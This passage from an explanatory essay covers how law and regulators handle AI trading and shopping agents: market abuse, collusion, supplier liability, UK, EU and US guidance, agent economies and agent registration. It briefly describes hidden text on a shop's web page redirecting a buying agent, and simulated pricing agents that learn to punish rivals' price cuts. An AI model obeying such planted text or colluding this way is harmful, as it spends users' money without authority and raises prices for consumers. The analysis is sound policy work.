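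Someone can try to mislead the market without placing any orders, for example by planting false data for trading agents to read. The Market Abuse Regulation already covers "any other behaviour" that sends misleading signals. But in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the Dutch securities regulator (AFM) thinks regulators may need to reinterpret those words so that they clearly include planting false data.

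### Competition law without an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, and Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers agreements and concerted practices. Rivals that only watch each other's prices and adapt to them usually break neither law. Agents that learn to punish competitors for price cuts, as a few have in simulations, could therefore keep prices high without their owners breaking either law.

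A shared supplier might provide the connection between competitors that a collusion claim requires. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that landlords were sharing confidential data through it. RealPage agreed in November 2025 to a proposed settlement that limits its use of such data. But sharing software is not enough by itself. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a US appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels had restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing software. Two trading firms that separately rent the same model look more like the hotels than the landlords, unless the supplier trained the model on both firms' private orders.

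Legislators could remove the legal requirement of an agreement between competitors and ban software that punishes rivals for cutting prices. But competitive shops also match rivals' lower prices, so an authority would have to show that the response was meant to deter price cuts or had that effect. The best available method is to force a copy of an agent to deviate from its usual pricing and observe the response, which requires access to the agents.

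### The company that supplies the model

A firm that pays for its agent's mistake can try to recover the money from the supplier, but contracts often cap what a software supplier owes. If the cap is a year's fees of $200,000 and the agent loses $5 million, the firm bears at least $4.8 million. Individuals have little more protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses.

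AI companies could also become subject to financial regulation in the UK as their products begin to arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers, Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) says that some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may become regulated as they evolve. For example, an assistant that explains share prices might need no authorisation until an update lets it trade. Carrying on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation is a criminal offence, so the supplier has to check whether each new feature needs it.

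The UK Treasury can also designate a company as a critical third party, which lets regulators oversee the services it provides to financial firms. Breeden explains that an AI provider could qualify if a failure or disruption of its services threatened financial stability. The regime is poorly suited to an agent that works without interruption but makes very bad trades. In April 2026 the Treasury expected to make its first designation decisions that year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

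### When an agent buys the wrong thing

If a customer asks an agent to buy one office chair and it orders ten, US rules on electronic payments probably won't help the customer. These rules limit a customer's losses from unauthorised transfers from a bank account. They generally don't protect a customer who gave someone else the means to pay, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's payments are no longer authorised. The customer probably bears the cost if the agent counts as such a person, and if it is merely the customer's tool, the payment is the customer's own.

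The customer has a better argument if hidden text on a shop's web page made the agent order ten, because a person without authority then caused the payment. The bank could still reply that the customer had given the agent access. The rules predate agents that a stranger can redirect in this way.

The customer may also have to honour the contract with the shop. In nearly every US state, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person has reviewed it. The customer might not be bound if the shop had reason to know that the order was a mistake. In the EU and UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days, so the customer could return nine of the chairs. But this right doesn't cover flights or hotel bookings for fixed dates, where an agent's mistake can be expensive.

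Businesses can't easily avoid responsibility for what their software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812 to a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

The FCA has said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Limits can also help settle disputes. If the payment company has a record that the agent was allowed to buy one chair for up to $200, the customer can show that an order for ten went beyond what they authorised.

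### Whether existing rules are enough

One side of the policy dispute, including the UK authorities, wants to keep technology-neutral rules, which judge a firm by its conduct and controls, whatever software it uses. *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the FCA and the Bank of England answered parliament's criticism by arguing that existing rules already apply to AI. In a consultation that the Bank and the FCA began in 2022, many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to using AI safely, though the firms among them had an interest in avoiding new rules.

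Special rules can also become outdated quickly. A rule requiring customers to approve every AI-prepared order would have fitted Interactive Brokers' service in June 2026, but would have prohibited the autonomous version the broker introduced within months. People who think that version is too risky would see that prohibition as an advantage.

Others want standards in place before agents are widespread. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests and for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The AFM wants supervisors to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale. It accepts that fully autonomous trading by agents is not yet widespread, so it argues for the standards as preparation rather than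 as a response to existing damage.

The AFM suggests that every agent able to place, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company responsible for it. Any agent created by such an agent would inherit its regulatory status, so a firm could not escape its duties by having its trading agent create another agent to send the orders. The proposal is less clear about an outside agent that the firm's agent hires, which might have a different sponsor.

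The two sides are closer than their language suggests, because the AFM also holds that firms are already fully accountable for their systems. A practical complaint about general rules is that firms don't know how to comply with them. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gave examples of good and poor practice in October, but the lawyer David Rundle thought they did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November and set out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA plans to update this guidance regularly, so it can respond to new products without new legislation.

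The EU could also tighten its rules by adding trading to the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which ESMA's briefing notes is open to annual review. CMS warns that adding trading could harm competitiveness and innovation. Trading systems that interact directly with people may already have to meet the Act's transparency requirements, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II*.

Technology-neutral rules seem adequate where compliance depends on how well a firm controlled its software. They are weaker where the law requires intent or an agreement, because guidance can't remove a statutory requirement. The best case for new law is therefore fairly narrow, covering the intent and agreement requirements and agents whose owners and suppliers are outside financial regulation.

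In April, three US bank regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), which does not cover AI agents because generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are still expected to determine suitable controls for agents through their own risk management. Including agents would have had limited effect anyway, because the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and contains no enforceable standards. Regulators can, however, act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

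American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the exclusion, arguing that no fixed framework could keep pace with the technology. A second opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that bankers have to sort out agentic AI for themselves. It also cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps. According to Leung (2026), in *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7*, the agencies' next step is a separate request for information on AI. Such a request gathers views but does not set rules.

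### Separate economies for agents

Existing rules assume that agents trade in markets built for people and firms. If agents mostly deal with one another, they might create markets of their own. The AFM notes that a system that brings together many agents' offers to buy and sell could count as a trading venue and need authorisation.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. These economies differ in whether someone planned them or they arose spontaneously, and in how far events can spread between them and the human economy.

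| | Sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A test market whose currency has no outside value | An agent market with controls on moving money in and out |
| Spontaneous | Agents that trade among themselves because dealing with people is impractical | Agents that use ordinary bank and brokerage accounts |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to emerge spontaneously, and to be open to the wider economy, unless somebody acts. A crash among agents could then spread directly to everyone else. They would prefer a deliberately designed agent economy that is partly separate from the wider one, perhaps with its own currency and limits on exchanging it for ordinary money. They also suggest giving each user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power, so that rich users couldn't outbid poor ones. They concede that more capable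 agents might still bid more skilfully.

The main objection to separating the agent economy from the human one is that it removes much of the agents' value. An agent that can't spend real money can't book a real hotel, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that a fully sealed economy would be useless. Partial separation would still leave companies exposed to losses. Suppose they buy $100 million of agent currency and can convert only $2 million a day back into dollars. If a crash halves the currency's value, the limit slows the rush to sell, but the companies still lose $50 million. A company that confined its agents to the sandbox would also lose business to companies that didn't, so governments or whole industries would have to act together.

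Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI systems would watch transactions and flag suspicious ones, automated adjudicators could freeze accounts temporarily, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. Before assigning liability, investigators would have to find the cause, which might be the model, the software around it, bad data, a malicious user, an attack by another agent, a failed safeguard or the interaction between agents.

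Harm from interactions between agents is the hardest kind to fit into existing law. Suppose ten firms' agents sell at the same time and the market crashes, but sales by any six of them would have been enough to cause the crash. Each firm can truthfully say that the crash would have happened without its agent. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. The victims would then have someone to sue, but firms that had never dealt with one another might have to pay for harm caused by each other's agents.

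### Registration, licences and legal status

Hadfield and Koh start from institutions that people take for granted, such as company registration. A company has to register before it can sue or be sued in a state's courts, which makes others willing to sign contracts with it. AI agents have no equivalent. One option is to register each contract-making agent to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything the agent does.

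Responsibility for an AI agent's conduct is hard to assign because the law rarely holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. A human agent's acts generally bind the principal only when they fall within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. Telling an AI agent to "go make $1 million" leaves that authority almost undefined. Registration would identify who should answer for an agent, but legislators would still have to decide whether that person must pay for conduct nobody could have predicted.

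The other option is to give agents legal personhood, as companies have. An agent could then sue and be sued in its own name, and it would need assets that a court could seize. The main objection is that its owner could use it to avoid liability. Suppose a strategy earns $20,000 but has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of harm, an expected cost of $50,000. A firm that had to pay for the harm would reject the strategy. If only the agent were liable, and it held $10,000 and passed its profits to the firm, the expected payment would be $500, and the strategy would look attractive to the firm.

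Compulsory insurance would correct this if insurers could price the risk. An insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $50,000, which is more than the strategy earns. But insurers have little history of agents' mistakes, so they would have to guess the odds. Owners can already put an agent into a company with few assets, so legal personhood for agents might do little more than give owners another way to avoid paying.

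Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of licensing agents in areas such as finance, as doctors and lawyers are licensed. A licence might require particular training and tests, or restrict the agent to approved platforms. They leave open whether public authorities or private bodies should issue licences, and whether a permanent record of past misconduct would do more good than harm. A long record lets others avoid an unreliable agent, but it can also concentrate business among a few agents with long, favourable histories.

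Any licensing authority would need to understand the models it approves. Regulators can crash-test a car without seeing inside the factory, but Hadfield and Koh argue that evaluating an advanced AI model also requires access to its training data and methods. AI companies keep these secret, and the models are too expensive for governments or universities to reproduce. Hadfield and Koh therefore want to reconsider how much companies may keep confidential. Companies might still manipulate what they disclose, as some banks have done with stress tests, so inspectors would also need to know what to look for.
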